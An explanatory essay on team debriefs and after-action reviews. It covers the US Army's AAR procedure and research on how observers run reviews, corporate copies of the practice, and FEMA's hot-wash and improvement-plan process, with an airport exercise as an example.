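# After-action reviews and team debriefs: how they work, what the evidence shows, and how AI safety teams could use them

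## What a debrief is, and what it is not

A debrief is a short, structured meeting in which the people who did a piece of work compare what they intended with what happened and decide what to change. The US Army gave the practice its modern form in the 1970s. *Debriefs* (Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues, 2018) recounts its later spread to hospitals, flight crews and fire services.

Suppose four people in a small research group owe a partner organisation a written report on a Friday and send it the following Tuesday. On Wednesday they meet for twenty minutes. They first ask what was supposed to happen. The engineer was supposed to finish the results by Monday, leaving the writer the rest of the week, but the engineer took "results" to mean a first pass while the writer was waiting for final numbers. They then ask what did happen. The engineer found a bug on Tuesday, reran everything and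 posted new numbers on Thursday evening. The writer remembers Friday morning, so they check the message log and confirm it was Thursday. Next they ask why. The engineer had told the team lead about the rerun, and the lead assumed that the writer knew. Finally, they ask what they should do differently. They agree that anyone who changes a number somebody else is waiting for will post a note in the shared channel the same day. They also agree to keep the Tuesday check, since it caught the bug before the partner did.

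Army trainers ask the same four questions, according to *Establishing an Intellectual and Theoretical Foundation for the After Action Review Process* (Bliss, Minnis and colleagues, 2011), a literature review for the Army's research institute. They ask what the unit planned, what actually happened, why events went that way, and what to change next time. It is easy to skip the question about the plan, but then the team has nothing to measure the outcome against. Asking all four questions is not enough, though. Bliss and colleagues quote Peter Senge, a well-known writer on how organisations learn, who complained in 2001 that companies trying to copy the Army's method kept reducing it to a "sterile technique".

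### The four defining elements

Researchers have proposed a stricter test, under which a meeting must have four elements to count as a debrief. A meeting that lacks one may still be worth holding.

| Element | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Active self-learning | Participants work out for themselves what happened and why | A coach, or the facilitator who runs the meeting, telling people how to improve |
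| Developmental intent | The main purpose is to learn, and no penalty follows | Performance appraisals; lessons that people pick up by accident |
| Specific events | The talk concerns one episode, meaning a bounded piece of work such as a drill or a report | General talk about strengths and weaknesses; all-round feedback on someone's competence |
| Multiple information sources | Several team members contribute, or one person plus an outside source such as an observer or a video | A private diary; solitary reflection |

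The meeting about the late report satisfies every criterion for a debrief, but small changes would disqualify it. If the lead had been collecting material for the engineer's annual review, the engineer would have had a reason not to mention the rerun. Psychologists who study appraisal have found that people become defensive and share less when they think a rating could hurt them, and that raters are less accurate when they know an administrative decision depends on the score.

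Or suppose the four had talked about how well they communicate in general. They would probably have resolved to communicate better, without committing anyone to a particular change. Discussing a specific event lets people examine particular decisions and what prompted them, and set goals concrete enough for someone to check a month later.

One person can hold a debrief with an observer or a recording of the work. They cannot debrief from memory alone, because one person remembers only part of an event and people find feedback easier to believe when it comes from more than one source.

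### Hard cases

A performance appraisal is not a debrief, because it is meant to produce a judgement that can affect pay or promotion. It also usually covers a year's work rather than a specific event, but it would still be an appraisal if the manager spent half of it on a single project.

A private diary entry can meet the definition of a debrief, but only if the writer uses a source besides her own memory. An engineer who writes about the late report at home that evening, relying only on her recollection, is not debriefing, however honest she is. She would be debriefing if she sat down the next day with the message log and the timestamps of each run.

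A debrief differs from a coach's critique in who draws the conclusions. In a critique, as Bliss and colleagues describe it, an evaluator tells trainees what they did well and badly. In an after-action review, the facilitator gives them information in a way that leads them to identify the good and the bad themselves. The practical argument for this approach is that people more readily accept a judgement they have reached on their own. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a facilitator also decides which facts to present and which questions to ask. One who keeps asking until somebody gives the answer she already had in mind is in effect giving a critique. Some people also call debriefs "critiques", according to Allen and colleagues.

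A general talk about the team's strengths is not a debrief because it isn't about a specific event. The team can easily fix this by asking when it last showed one of those strengths and discussing that occasion.

A published incident investigation shares two of the four elements of a debrief, because it deals with a specific event and usually draws on far more evidence than any team could assemble in an afternoon. But the people who did the work mostly give testimony while others, often outsiders, do the reasoning, and the investigators may go on to assign responsibility. The team involved can still hold its own debrief, using the published findings as one source. A debrief can also produce a written record without becoming an investigation. Some hospitals hold a "post-fall huddle" after a patient falls, which Allen and colleagues describe as quite formal. Staff answer set questions about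 the root cause, record the answers and share them with the rest of the organisation. The huddle remains a debrief as long as the staff involved do the analysis, and do it to prevent the next fall.

A debrief can also be very short. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes one that takes about three minutes or less. The team leader usually starts and runs it, asking what went well and what the team could improve, and avoids blaming any individual.

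### Psychological debriefing after trauma

Psychological debriefing shares the name but has a different aim, which is to ease distress and prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, developed its best-known form, critical incident stress debriefing, for emergency crews. A trained leader takes a small group through seven phases, from the facts of the incident through thoughts, reactions and symptoms to advice on coping. Whether this works is disputed. A 2002 review from Cochrane, a body that pools medical trials, concluded that it was ineffective, as Stileman and Jones note in *Revisiting the debriefing debate*. *The Effectiveness of Debriefing on the Mental Health of Rescue Teams* (Ancarani, Garijo Añaños and colleagues, 2025) found six trials among soldiers and emergency workers, rated only one as high quality, and reported mixed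 results. In a trial with 952 US peacekeepers, the sessions did not speed recovery overall. Among the soldiers who had faced the most stress, those who attended reported slightly fewer PTSD symptoms than those who took a stress management class, but more alcohol problems. Earlier reviews, which also covered the general public, raised the possibility that a single session makes some people worse. These trials measured symptoms and drinking rather than later job performance, so they are not evidence for or against the four-question meeting. They do mean that a team coming out of something frightening should not expect a performance debrief to serve as treatment.

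### Why a debrief might work

Skilled people do much of their work by habit. In *After-Event Reviews*, Ellis and Davidi (2005) argue that a review makes them pay conscious attention to that work. They describe three processes that take place in a review, which are self-explanation, data verification and feedback.

Self-explanation means that participants account for their own successes and failures. This tends to produce if–then rules that carry over to the next job, such as "if I rerun the results, then the writer needs to know today". The idea comes from learning research in which psychologists improved people's skills by getting them to explain their own actions. Ellis and Davidi also cite a 1989 review of 19 studies, in which giving elaborate explanations was more strongly associated with individual achievement than receiving them was. If that holds at work, participants will benefit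 more from explaining what happened than from hearing a coach explain it.

Data verification means checking one's own version against other people's. There is plenty to check. Confirmation bias leads people to overlook information that does not fit what they already believed, and hindsight bias lets the outcome colour their view of the decisions that led to it, so that managers tend to rate a past decision as good when it happened to turn out well. Memory also fills its own gaps. Bliss and colleagues give the example of a trainee who recalls more enemy soldiers on the battlefield than were there, because that is what he expected to see. He will then reject feedback that contradicts the memory, which is why they want facilitators to replay a record of the action wherever one exists. Colleagues cannot make him change his mind, but on Ellis and Davidi's account he at least has to think through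 what they say before he dismisses it. (The term has since drifted. In the Association for Psychological Science's *From Failing to Fortune*, data verification means thinking up other approaches one could have taken and imagining how they would have turned out.)

Unlike a score, the feedback in a debrief covers the steps of the work as well as the result, which gives people something to act on. For example, knowing only that a report was four days late is less useful than knowing that one unannounced rerun caused the delay and that Tuesday's check worked.

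Another mechanism applies only to teams. A mental model is a person's working understanding of how a task or system fits together, and Bliss and colleagues report that groups perform better when their members' models match. Under pressure, such a team needs to talk less because members can offer what a colleague is about to need without being asked. Allen and colleagues describe a related process they call sensemaking. Each person saw a different part of the event, and the group combines the parts in discussion until its members agree enough to learn from it, which takes much less than full agreement. After the Wednesday meeting, all four people know that the writer's week depends on the final numbers, which only the writer knew before.

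All of these mechanisms can fail. A team can come to share a wrong picture of the task. Expertise and authority partly determine whose version people accept, as Ellis and Davidi concede, so people may accept the boss's mistaken recollection. Allen and colleagues warn that a poor debrief can entrench an inaccurate account of the event, spread responsibility so widely that nobody holds it, and lead to groupthink.

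In 2013, researchers had still largely not tested which of the mechanisms makes debriefs effective. Two years earlier, Bliss and colleagues had found only a few theoretical models of the after-action review, none of them properly validated. As late as 2018, Allen and colleagues found ample evidence that holding debriefs is better than not holding them, but very little research on what people say and do during them. Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, pooled 61 studies and found a clear average gain from debriefs, but this doesn't show which part of the meeting produced the gain.

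Ellis and Davidi studied how reviews affect people's thinking as well as their performance. Two companies of Israeli soldiers on a ground navigation course held a review after each day's exercise. One company reviewed only its failures. The other also reviewed its successes, and its navigation improved significantly more. The soldiers' mental models were at first richer for failed exercises than for successful ones, with more concepts and more links between them, but the gap closed over later measurements. This fits the idea that people rarely ask why things went well, and that a review can make them ask. The evidence on mechanism is weak, though. The army would not allow a group that held no review or one that reviewed only successes, and any other difference between the two companies could have affected the result. Mental models became richer as navigation improved, but that does not show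 that one caused the other.

### Related words

Allen and colleagues find that "after-event review", "huddle", "hot wash" and "post-mortem" are all used for much the same meeting, and Keiser and Arthur treat "after-action review" and "debrief" as synonyms. It is clearer to use "debrief" as the general term and give the others narrower meanings.

A hot wash is a brief discussion straight after an exercise or an emergency, before people leave. Engineers commonly use "post-mortem", sometimes for a meeting and sometimes for the document it produces. The meeting is a debrief if it passes the four-part test, but the word suggests that something has to go wrong first, and the navigation experiment is a reason to review successes too. Software teams hold retrospectives regularly, often every couple of weeks. A retrospective is a debrief if it reviews a particular piece of work, but not if it is a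 general talk about how everybody feels about the team. "After-action review", or AAR, is best kept for the US Army's own form of the debrief, in which a unit discovers for itself what happened, why, and what to sustain or improve.

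## The US Army's after-action review

### From combat interviews to mock battles

The designers of the Army's after-action review tried to get rid of one older practice and copied another, the group interviews that S. L. A. Marshall held with soldiers during the Second World War. The Army had assigned Marshall, a journalist and historian, to record the war's battles as they unfolded. He started in the Pacific, where he could not work out the order of events in a battle from official records. So he gathered the soldiers as soon as the fighting was over and questioned them as a group, leading them through the battle. Morrison and Meliza (1999), in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, count over 2,000 of these interviews in Europe alone by the end of the war. Marshall and his colleagues later used the method in Korea and Vietnam.

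Morrison and Meliza regard the interviews as objective and reliable. Salter and Klein (2007), in *After Action Reviews*, call them arguably the first AARs, but mention that critics have sometimes disparaged Marshall's work for its limited numbers. The method also relied on participants' memories, and if a whole company agreed on something that had not happened, Marshall had little to check it against. The Army borrowed his format rather than his findings, so doubts about the findings do not count directly against the AAR. The reliance on memory is a more serious problem, and Army researchers spent the following decades trying to reduce it.

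They wanted to get rid of the performance critique, which until the 1970s was how most units learned how they had done in a mock battle. Human umpires decided whether an attack had succeeded based on factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the battle, the senior umpire announced the result and lectured the unit on its errors. Soldiers often did not believe him, and many resented him. By the early 1970s, Army trainers largely agreed that the critique was making units worse.

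In 1971 General William Westmoreland, then the Army's chief of staff, asked a board of officers to look for better ways of training units. The board liked the idea of lasers that would register hits, but expected them to take at least 12 years to develop, so it asked the Army Research Institute for something that could be ready sooner. The institute fielded its first system in 1973. Every soldier wore a number on his helmet and had a telescope on his rifle. To shoot an opponent, he read the number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. That controller passed it to one on the other side, who declared the man a casualty. Soldiers could find out who had shot whom, and during the early trials they started meeting, without being told to, to piece together what had happened. The institute's researchers developed the first after-action reviews for these exercises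 in the mid-1970s.

The lasers, known as MILES, arrived in 1980. The Army first used them at the National Training Center in the California desert, which held its first mock battles between live forces in 1982. The centre inherited the review, although people often trace its origin there, as *Learning in the Thick of It* (Darling, Parry and Moore, Harvard Business Review, 2005) does. At first, the centre nearly turned the review back into a critique. According to The Systems Thinker's *Emergent Learning in Action*, an expert observer would dissect what the unit had done wrong and hand over a checklist for the next mission. Unit leaders became defensive. Soldiers learned what to do without learning why, so they struggled when the situation changed. Over the next two decades, the staff turned the observers into facilitators and started holding reviews at platoon level and working up the chain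 of command.

The research institute evaluated the new mock battles in the 1970s and found that they trained tactical skills well. However, nobody evaluated the reviews separately. The mock battles introduced credible scoring and the reviews together, so their early success does not show how much the reviews contributed.

### Planning, discussion and follow-up

The Army wrote the procedure down in Training Circular 25-20 (1993), a 31-page booklet. It revised the material in the *Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013) and again in Training Circular 7-0.1, which it announced in February 2025 in *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0*. The steps have hardly changed. Leaders plan the review, prepare for it, hold it and follow it up.

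Leaders start planning a formal review six to eight weeks before the training, while they are still finishing the training plan. The commander decides which tasks the review will cover, when the unit will stop for a review, who will observe and who will attend. Everyone attends squad and platoon reviews, but reviews at company level and above may include only leaders and other key people. The 2013 guide allows 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon, an hour for a company and about two hours for a battalion.

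The Army has called the observer an observer-controller and, more recently, an observer coach/trainer. Observers have to be good at the tasks they are watching. Ideally they should also rank at least as high as the unit's leader, but commanders who have to choose should put experience ahead of rank. In the guide's example, a staff sergeant who has served as a tank platoon sergeant will make a better observer of a tank platoon than a higher-ranking sergeant who has not.

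Preparation mostly means deciding what to look at. A mock battle contains far more events than anyone can discuss in 45 minutes, so the observer reads the unit's orders and picks a few events that matter most, such as the leader issuing the order or the first contact with the enemy. He makes sure he is in the right place to see them, and he notes the time of everything he sees so that he can combine his notes with those of other observers. He also studies the published standard for each task, which lists the steps and how well a unit should perform them. An Army platoon can therefore compare its performance with a written standard as well as with its own plan. Few civilian teams have comparable standards.

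Observers typically open the review by telling the unit that everyone should take part, that rank does not decide who is right and that people should listen without being thin-skinned. The facilitator then takes the group through the four questions, covering the key events in chronological order, by function (such as artillery or supply) or by theme. He asks open-ended questions and speaks only when necessary. In 2006 the handbook for observers at the Joint Readiness Training Center, the Army's training centre for light infantry at Fort Polk, Louisiana, suggested spending a quarter of the time on what happened, a quarter on why and half on how to fix it.

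Follow-up can mean retraining the task immediately, changing the unit's standing procedures or passing a lesson on to others. The unit is supposed to name the person responsible for each change before the review ends. The Army has tied the review more explicitly to what comes next since January 2026, when it completed a set of four training circulars. In the U.S. Army's *The Training Management Directorate underneath the Combined Arms Command* (2026), the commander takes the results to a training meeting and decides whether the unit reached the proficiency he wanted and whether it needs to repeat the event.

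Soldiers are supposed to reach their own conclusions, but the 2002 version of Field Manual 7-0 also told leaders to guide the discussion so that those conclusions would be consistent with Army doctrine and standards. Usually both are possible, because the standards exist for good reasons that a competent unit can find for itself. But if the observer thinks a platoon has reached the wrong conclusion, he has to choose which instruction to follow.

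### Formal and informal reviews, in training and in combat

An informal review covers the same questions with much less equipment. In the 2013 guide's example, a squad has just destroyed an enemy observation post during an exercise. The squad leader gathers everyone on the spot, lays out pinecones to represent the squad's members and talks through the engagement from start to finish. The squad can use what it learns within the hour. Formal reviews have better evidence because there is time to collect maps, recordings and several observers' notes, but the unit may not be able to try out its conclusions for days. *Army Seizing Chance to Learn* (2023) compares the practice to the "chalk talks" that sports teams hold around a blackboard shortly after a game.

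The Army uses the same four-part structure in combat. The 2025 circular briefly covers this as a way to apply lessons quickly during an operation. But a unit on a real operation usually has no neutral observer or laser record, and it cannot ask the enemy what he was trying to do. At the training centres, members of the opposing force sometimes come to the review and explain how the unit's actions looked to them.

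In the 1980s the Army tried to make training reviews more like those in combat. Its network of tank simulators, SIMNET, had no instructors because the developers reasoned that a unit at war has only its own chain of command. Morrison and Meliza think this gave units too much freedom over their own training and risked wasting what the simulators could teach. In the early 1990s the Army's research institute introduced set exercises with observers who ran frequent, focused reviews.

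### One platoon's review, from intent to retraining

Morrison and Meliza describe a fictional exercise in which one tank platoon is supposed to watch the enemy from a covering position, ready to fire, while a second platoon crosses open ground. The first platoon arrives late, nobody fires, and the enemy destroys the second platoon. They use the case to illustrate a company-level review. With some added details, also invented, it can show how the late platoon might run its own review.

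Before the exercise, the company commander explains his intent, which is to get the second platoon across the open ground intact. The observer reads the order, decides the covering position is critical, and waits there to take notes. After the exercise, the observer gathers the first platoon and asks a driver, rather than the platoon leader, what the platoon was there to do. The driver says they had to reach the ridge. A gunner corrects him, saying they had to be ready to fire by the time the second platoon moved. In the first few minutes, the platoon learns that some of its members had mistaken reaching the ridge for the task itself.

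The observer then shows them a timeline of their movement. (Morrison and Meliza mention a similar display, developed for SIMNET, that could show long halts and so explain why a unit reached its position late.) The platoon halted three times and reached the ridge ten minutes after the second platoon had set off. The observer asks them to explain the halts. Each tank commander had stopped whenever he lost sight of the tank in front. Nobody had reported the delay by radio, because nobody realised that the second platoon was moving at a fixed time.

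The platoon settles on two changes. Its tanks will keep moving to the next agreed point if they lose sight of each other, and the platoon will report any halt that threatens the timetable. It also decides to keep what worked on the ridge, where the crews found their targets quickly. The platoon sergeant takes charge of practising the movement. The platoon leader takes a third proposal to the company review because it would also apply to the other platoon. The second platoon would leave when a radio call confirms that the first is in position, rather than at a set time.

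That afternoon both platoons run the crossing again using the radio call. If the call works, the company writes it into its standing procedures, and at the next training meeting the commander decides whether the platoons need to practice the crossing again at night. If it fails, for example because the radio network is too busy, they can hold another review to work out what the first one missed.

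### How good observers end up lecturing

Salter and Klein studied how closely real reviews follow this procedure. Three researchers attended six platoon and company reviews at the Joint Readiness Training Center in 2006, and two watched videotapes of 34 more. They compared all 40 with the 1993 circular.

Most observers knew the steps and obviously wanted to help. Some ran superb reviews, and after one of them several soldiers shook the observer's hand. But many observers, including some of the most proficient, gave the unit so much information that the discussion became a lecture.

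Prepared slides were often to blame. Observers or commanders chose "focus items" in advance, and some observers then covered them whether or not they were relevant to the unit's performance. One observer asked a unit whether it had taken any detainees, heard that it had not, and discussed how to handle them anyway. Another tried to get a unit to accept his pre-combat inspection checklist, although its members told him they already had one and followed it. Others made soldiers read long quotations aloud, and the soldiers stumbled over the unfamiliar words.

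Observers also shut down discussions without meaning to. Some put each question to the platoon leader or first sergeant, and after a few minutes everybody else stopped trying to answer. Some answered their own questions when nobody spoke up right away. Others began with a story about their own time in Iraq, so the soldiers knew the observer was about to give the answer. Soldiers visibly paid less attention once the lecturing began, however good the information was.

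The best observers waited out silences. They asked the most junior soldiers first, since privates have little to add once the first sergeant has listed everything. One showed photographs of the unit and asked what was going on in them. When a soldier fired his weapon by accident, the unit's observer had to make it a focus of the review. The safety catch had been off, but the observer went on to ask the unit what it had learned. The discussion showed that the soldier had had very little training on that weapon, and his platoon leader decided to train everyone on all the platoon's weapons.

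Researchers had seen these problems before 2007. Salter and Klein cite a 1987 study of six videotaped reviews in which leaders made 1,959 comments and asked 354 questions. A later analysis of tapes from the training centres found that unit members participated at a high level in only a quarter of the reviews.

Observers had heard many times that a review is not a lecture, but they kept lecturing, partly because the Army picks them for their knowledge of the job. People who know the answer find it hard to stay quiet while others look for it. Salter and Klein suggest that people who see themselves mainly as trainers may struggle to switch to asking questions. The slides made it worse, because observers who have prepared material feel they have to get through it. Long-serving observers had much the same difficulties as novices.

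The observers' training also included little practice. New observers attended a three-day course with one 80-minute class on after-action reviews, taught with 74 slides. They then learned by watching colleagues, who might not run reviews well themselves. Once they were running reviews, they got little feedback and faced no consequences for ignoring the standard.

Salter and Klein recommended that senior observers drop in on reviews unannounced for five or ten minutes and give feedback afterwards. They wanted the class held earlier in the course, with videos of good and bad reviews and a chance to practise. They also suggested that, because observers work in pairs, either one should be free to interrupt the other, regardless of rank, when he starts to monopolise the discussion. They drafted a 23-item rating scale, which included whether the observer asked probing questions or only yes-or-no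 ones. The centre's staff drew up an action plan as soon as they heard the findings.

The rating scale's suggested times for each part of a review add up to nearly two hours, including 45 minutes for focus items and 40 for the unit's assessment of itself. The Army's guide gives a platoon only 30 to 45 minutes. A review at the end of a long exercise has more to cover, but an observer with that much time will be tempted to fill it with slides.

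This is good evidence about what observers do, though it comes from a single training centre and the researchers did not choose the tapes they received. It is weaker evidence about the consequences. Salter and Klein believed that units benefited less from lectures, which is plausible, but they did not measure whether those units did worse in their next exercise.

### Whether more data helps

The slides were a small example of the data the Army has been adding to its reviews since it introduced the lasers. SIMNET could record every vehicle's position, speed and gun direction, but at first trainers had few ways to use this data. They might replay a 15-minute engagement before learning that only two of a platoon's four tanks had fired, which a simple table would have shown immediately. The research institute built a system that produced such tables, but it could not start preparing displays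 until the exercise ended, so units often waited longer than the 10 to 20 minutes trainers considered acceptable. A successor system prepared the displays during the exercise and had a menu ready within 10 minutes.

The latest version is the Data Assessment Tool, which Bourke (2025) describes in *Updating the After-Action Review*. Daniel Bourke, the Army officer who first developed it, served as an observer at the Joint Pacific Multinational Readiness Center, a newer training centre that also runs exercises abroad. He complains that in many reviews events blur together and opinions dominate the conversation. With the tool, observers in the field fill in short digital forms, recording, for example, an enemy contact or how long a casualty evacuation took. Software posts each report to a shared channel within seconds and updates charts that commanders can view during the exercise. Without an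 internet connection, observers radio their reports to an operator who types them in. The centre first used the tool in the Philippines and later in Hawaii and Alaska. Bourke expects all the Army's combat training centres to adopt it as their baseline, and wants to connect it to the Army's data platform and to approved AI applications.

The tool may well improve reviews. A platoon that spends half an hour arguing about when the medics arrived has less time to discuss why they were slow. A chart can settle that argument, particularly if both sides trust it. Soldiers may also accept a number more readily than an umpire's opinion, which was the case for using the telescopes and lasers.

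But the tool speeds up answering what happened, which was already the easiest question. Salter and Klein point out that a unit can answer it from the record, but has to solve a problem together to work out why it happened. A chart might show that evacuations took 40 minutes without showing that the medics were waiting for a message that nobody sent. The charts also rest largely on observers' reports, so they can contain the same errors of judgement while looking more objective.

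A dashboard full of charts could turn an observer into a lecturer, as the 2006 reviews suggest slides can. Earlier research for the Army found that veteran observers wanted every display they could get, while newer ones worried about having too much information. The same researchers advised trainers to use only displays that support a point they need to make. Bourke's tool also shows senior commanders a unit's results as they come in, which is useful for running an exercise but could make soldiers more careful about what they admit afterwards. Bourke reports no comparison between reviews with and without the tool, so it is too early to say which effect is larger. A simple test would be to count questions and comments in both kinds of review, as researchers did in 1987, and see whether soldiers talk more or less with the tool.

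### The opposing force

The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, a standing brigade of about 2,500 soldiers that played the enemy at the National Training Center, probably had the most practice at after-action reviews. Every month it fought a new visiting brigade of more than 4,000 soldiers with better equipment. The regiment nearly always won, although it shared its earlier methods with the visitors. Darling and colleagues credit the way it used after-action reviews. Joseph Moore, one of the co-authors, had commanded the regiment.

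On their account, most of what made the reviews work happened before the fight. The commander wrote an order in four parts: the task, its purpose, his thinking about how to achieve it and the result he wanted. Subordinate leaders then described the mission back to him in their own words, which brought out misunderstandings. Next, they rehearsed, often on a scale model of the battlefield with hills of sand and spray-painted roads. As the second-in-command called out each phase, the leaders walked to where they expected to be and said what they would be doing. The regiment therefore started the fight with a set of predictions that the review could compare with what happened.

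The regiment held dozens of reviews a week at different levels, some of them ten-minute huddles around the hood of a vehicle. Formal reviews began with the ground rules, even when participants already knew them. Participants set rank aside and discussed only their own unit's issues, because their commanders held separate reviews for theirs. Senior leaders were the first to admit mistakes. Subordinates who knew a review was coming also pressed vague commanders to be clear during planning, so that the vagueness would not come out later.

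In one fight, the regiment had to defend a cave complex full of munitions. The attacking infantry took the route that the regiment's commanders least expected, the scouts were slow to notice and report it, and the attackers broke through before the reserves arrived. The obvious lesson was to hit enemy infantry before they got out of their trucks, but the regiment's leaders did not think that was enough. Scouts would have to choose better patrol routes and observation points, and the staff would have to learn to use the scouts' reports to aim artillery at a moving target in the dark. Then they would have to test whether they could find the infantry sooner and whether doing so affected the mission. The leaders assumed that most lessons from a first review were incomplete or wrong, so they did not count a lesson as learned until soldiers had changed what they did and seen that it worked.

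This is at most suggestive evidence that reviews win battles. The regiment fought on the same desert every month, with far more practice than any visiting unit, and would probably have won often without reviews. Darling and colleagues emphasize that when the regiment deployed overseas, the Army was satisfied with the National Guard unit that replaced it and kept up the reviews. But the Guard unit had fought alongside the regiment for ten years, so it had learned much more from it than how to run reviews. The case does show convincingly how much work a review can involve beyond the meeting itself.

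### Companies that copied the meeting

Companies adopted the review in the 1990s, largely through retired officers. Shell Oil was among the first, after Gordon Sullivan, a former Army general on its board, suggested it. Accounts differ on whether Shell began in 1994 or 1998. The CIA's *The Case for After Action Reports* notes that businesses rarely copy management practices from government bureaucracies.

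Many copies of the Army's review did not work. Darling and colleagues looked at reviews and similar exercises in more than a dozen companies, nonprofits and government agencies, and found that few learned much from them. At a large manufacturer, a leader was several hours into a gruelling review of a failed project when she realised that the team was finding the same mistakes people had already found in reviews of two earlier breakdowns. A telecoms company held rigorous reviews and added a new check for every problem, but applied none of the lessons to its current projects. After several months the checks were causing delays. A public agency asked team leaders to fill in a questionnaire at the end of projects that had lasted years. Few did, and their answers were cheerful but useless.

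Each of these organisations kept the discussion but dropped the follow-up. An Army platoon holds a review because it will fight again tomorrow, and its members will use the lessons they draw. A corporate team often reviews a finished project, writes a report for somebody else and disbands. Its members have little reason to be candid, since they will not benefit and may look bad. Darling and colleagues say that some companies even take AAR to stand for "after-action report".

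This also means that a company cannot fix the problem just by running a better meeting. It needs a task that the same people will do again soon. The Systems Thinker gives the example of a manager at Geerlings & Wade, a wine retailer, who had to open 16 warehouses and treated the job as opening one warehouse 16 times. The first took six weeks and the second, after a review, took two. Second attempts tend to go faster anyway, so the review does not account for all of the improvement.

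Some companies say they have made the practice stick. In *The US Army's Secret to Building a Leader-Driven, Learning Culture*, Ivany quotes Nestlé USA's head of learning, who says reviews have become part of the company's culture over about 12 years. This is the company's own assessment, but it at least shows that the habit can outlast a management fashion. The Systems Thinker recommends committing to at least four or five linked sessions rather than judging reviews on a single trial, because people need time to trust that they can speak frankly about their boss. *Learning in the Thick of It*, the Harvard Business Review's summary of the article by Darling and colleagues, published by CBS News, adds a short meeting before the work starts, in which the team states the results it intends, the problems it expects, what it knows from similar projects and what should make this one succeed.

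### Passing lessons on

A unit that learns well may still keep its lessons to itself, so the Army runs a separate system for sharing them. The U.S. Army's *Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022), a regulation that covers the regular Army, the National Guard and the Reserve, governs this system. The 2025 circular also stresses recording lessons so that they can improve performance across the Army. Sharing lessons is harder in some ways than a platoon's own review. A platoon can test its conclusion the same afternoon, but someone in another unit who reads it a year later has to work out whether it applies to them, and nobody may ever check whether they used it.

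The war in Iraq raised doubts about how well the Army as a whole learned. In 1994 General Sullivan claimed that it was already a learning organisation. The U.S. Army's *Can the Army Become a Learning Organization* asks why, if so, it was so slow to respond to the Iraqi insurgency. It considers the possibility that Sullivan was thinking about the structure of the force, whereas the insurgency demanded new strategy and tactics. A platoon's review was unlikely to fix that kind of problem. Platoons can find and fix their own mistakes, such as arriving late or failing to report a halt. But if the mission rests on a mistaken idea of what kind of war it is, the ground rule about sticking to the unit's own issues means that question goes up the chain of command, where someone has to hold a separate review.

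## Hot washes and improvement plans in emergency management

Emergency managers in the United States follow the review meeting with a written after-action report and improvement plan (AAR/IP), which gives each fix an owner and a date. They need a written plan because a fire department that has just rehearsed a plane crash with police, ambulance crews and airport staff often can't change anything important until those organisations agree, and it may not work with them again for a year. A tank platoon, by comparison, can start changing how it reports a halt the same afternoon.

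The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that leads the national response to disasters, publishes the guidance emergency managers follow, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). Its first volume came out in 2002. DHS's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume III* (2007) set out eight steps, from planning the evaluation to tracking the fixes. The current edition, FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), follows much the same sequence. It was released on 5 February 2020, according to FEMA's *NIMS Alert 03-20* (2020).

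### From the hot wash to the improvement plan

Before an exercise, planners write down what counts as good performance. A typical target is to contain hazardous leaks at a given number of sites within a given number of hours. Evaluators carry a guide that lists the targets and the tasks needed to meet them. Emergency services are therefore among the few civilian organisations with something like the Army's written standards, although each city or county sets its own.

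Right after the exercise, the players (the people who responded to the simulated emergency) hold a hot wash. An experienced facilitator asks what went well and what needs work, and the players fill in feedback forms. An older FEMA course page recommends a separate hot wash for each functional area, led by the evaluator or controller who watched that area. Controllers run the exercise and feed in scripted events. After a real emergency, people may be too busy to meet immediately, so the State of Ohio allows three business days. According to Ohio's guide, evaluators can also use the hot wash to fill gaps in their notes.

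This step is the closest to a debrief, and the only one at which the people who did the work are sure to be present while they still remember it. But if the firefighters and the police meet separately, neither group hears how its actions looked to the other.

The controllers and evaluators then hold their own meeting, where each describes the area they watched. Together, their accounts cover the whole exercise, but the players are no longer there. FEMA calls this meeting a debrief, although it would not meet the test in the first section, because the people in the room are analysing somebody else's work.

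Next, the evaluators draft the report. They combine their notes, logs and forms into a single account of who did what and when, leaving the causes for a separate root-cause analysis. Then they compare the account with the targets and sort their observations into strengths and areas for improvement. This is more careful than a tired group could manage in half an hour. But the evaluators work out the reasons, using the players as a source of data, whereas in an Army review the participants work out the reasons themselves.

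The draft goes to the participating organisations, whose senior leaders or their deputies confirm the findings. At an after-action meeting, the organisations try to reach consensus on the findings, the corrective actions, and an owner and deadline for each. This review brings in people with the authority to change budgets or procedures, but it also gives agencies a chance to block findings that embarrass them.

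The improvement plan lists the agreed actions, which should be specific and measurable and have a deadline. Even the example in FEMA's guidance falls short of this. In it, several organisations in an imaginary Central City are confused about who does what when hazardous material leaks, so the city will hold a seminar. The example sets a date for finishing the plans for the seminar and another, two weeks later, for working out whom to invite, but none for the seminar itself. It also includes no way to find out whether the confusion has gone. FEMA tells organisations to track each action until it is complete and to have some system for validating it afterwards, but devotes only a paragraph to how to do this.

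### One airport's plan

Lakeland Linder Regional Airport in Florida held a full-scale exercise called Mallard Challenge on 6 February 2013. The National Academies' *Post-event Documentation/After Action Review & Improvement Plan* reprints the resulting plan as an example. The full report was 41 pages long, including about five pages of hot-wash comments. The reprint omits the comments, but readers can often guess the complaint behind a recommendation.

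Under the incident command system, the standard American scheme for running an emergency, somebody takes command as soon as the first crew arrives. At an airport, that crew is likely to be the airport's own firefighters, who also have to fight the fire on the plane. The plan makes three recommendations about who should be in charge. The airport crews should train to take command on arrival. The second responder to arrive, from any service, should then take over so that the crew can get back to the fire. When senior officers arrive, the handover to them should happen face to face. Somebody at the hot wash probably said that the firefighters had been trying to do two jobs at once, or that nobody knew who had taken over from them.

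| Recommendation | Corrective action | Owner | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport fire crews take command on arrival | Schedule training | Fire department | 31 July 2013 |
| Second responder to arrive takes over command | Update procedures, schedule training | Fire and police departments | "On-Going" |
| Use plain language on the radio instead of number codes | Conduct training | All agencies | 31 July 2013 |
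| Hold a no-notice drill in darkness or bad weather | Schedule drill | Fire department | 30 September 2013 |

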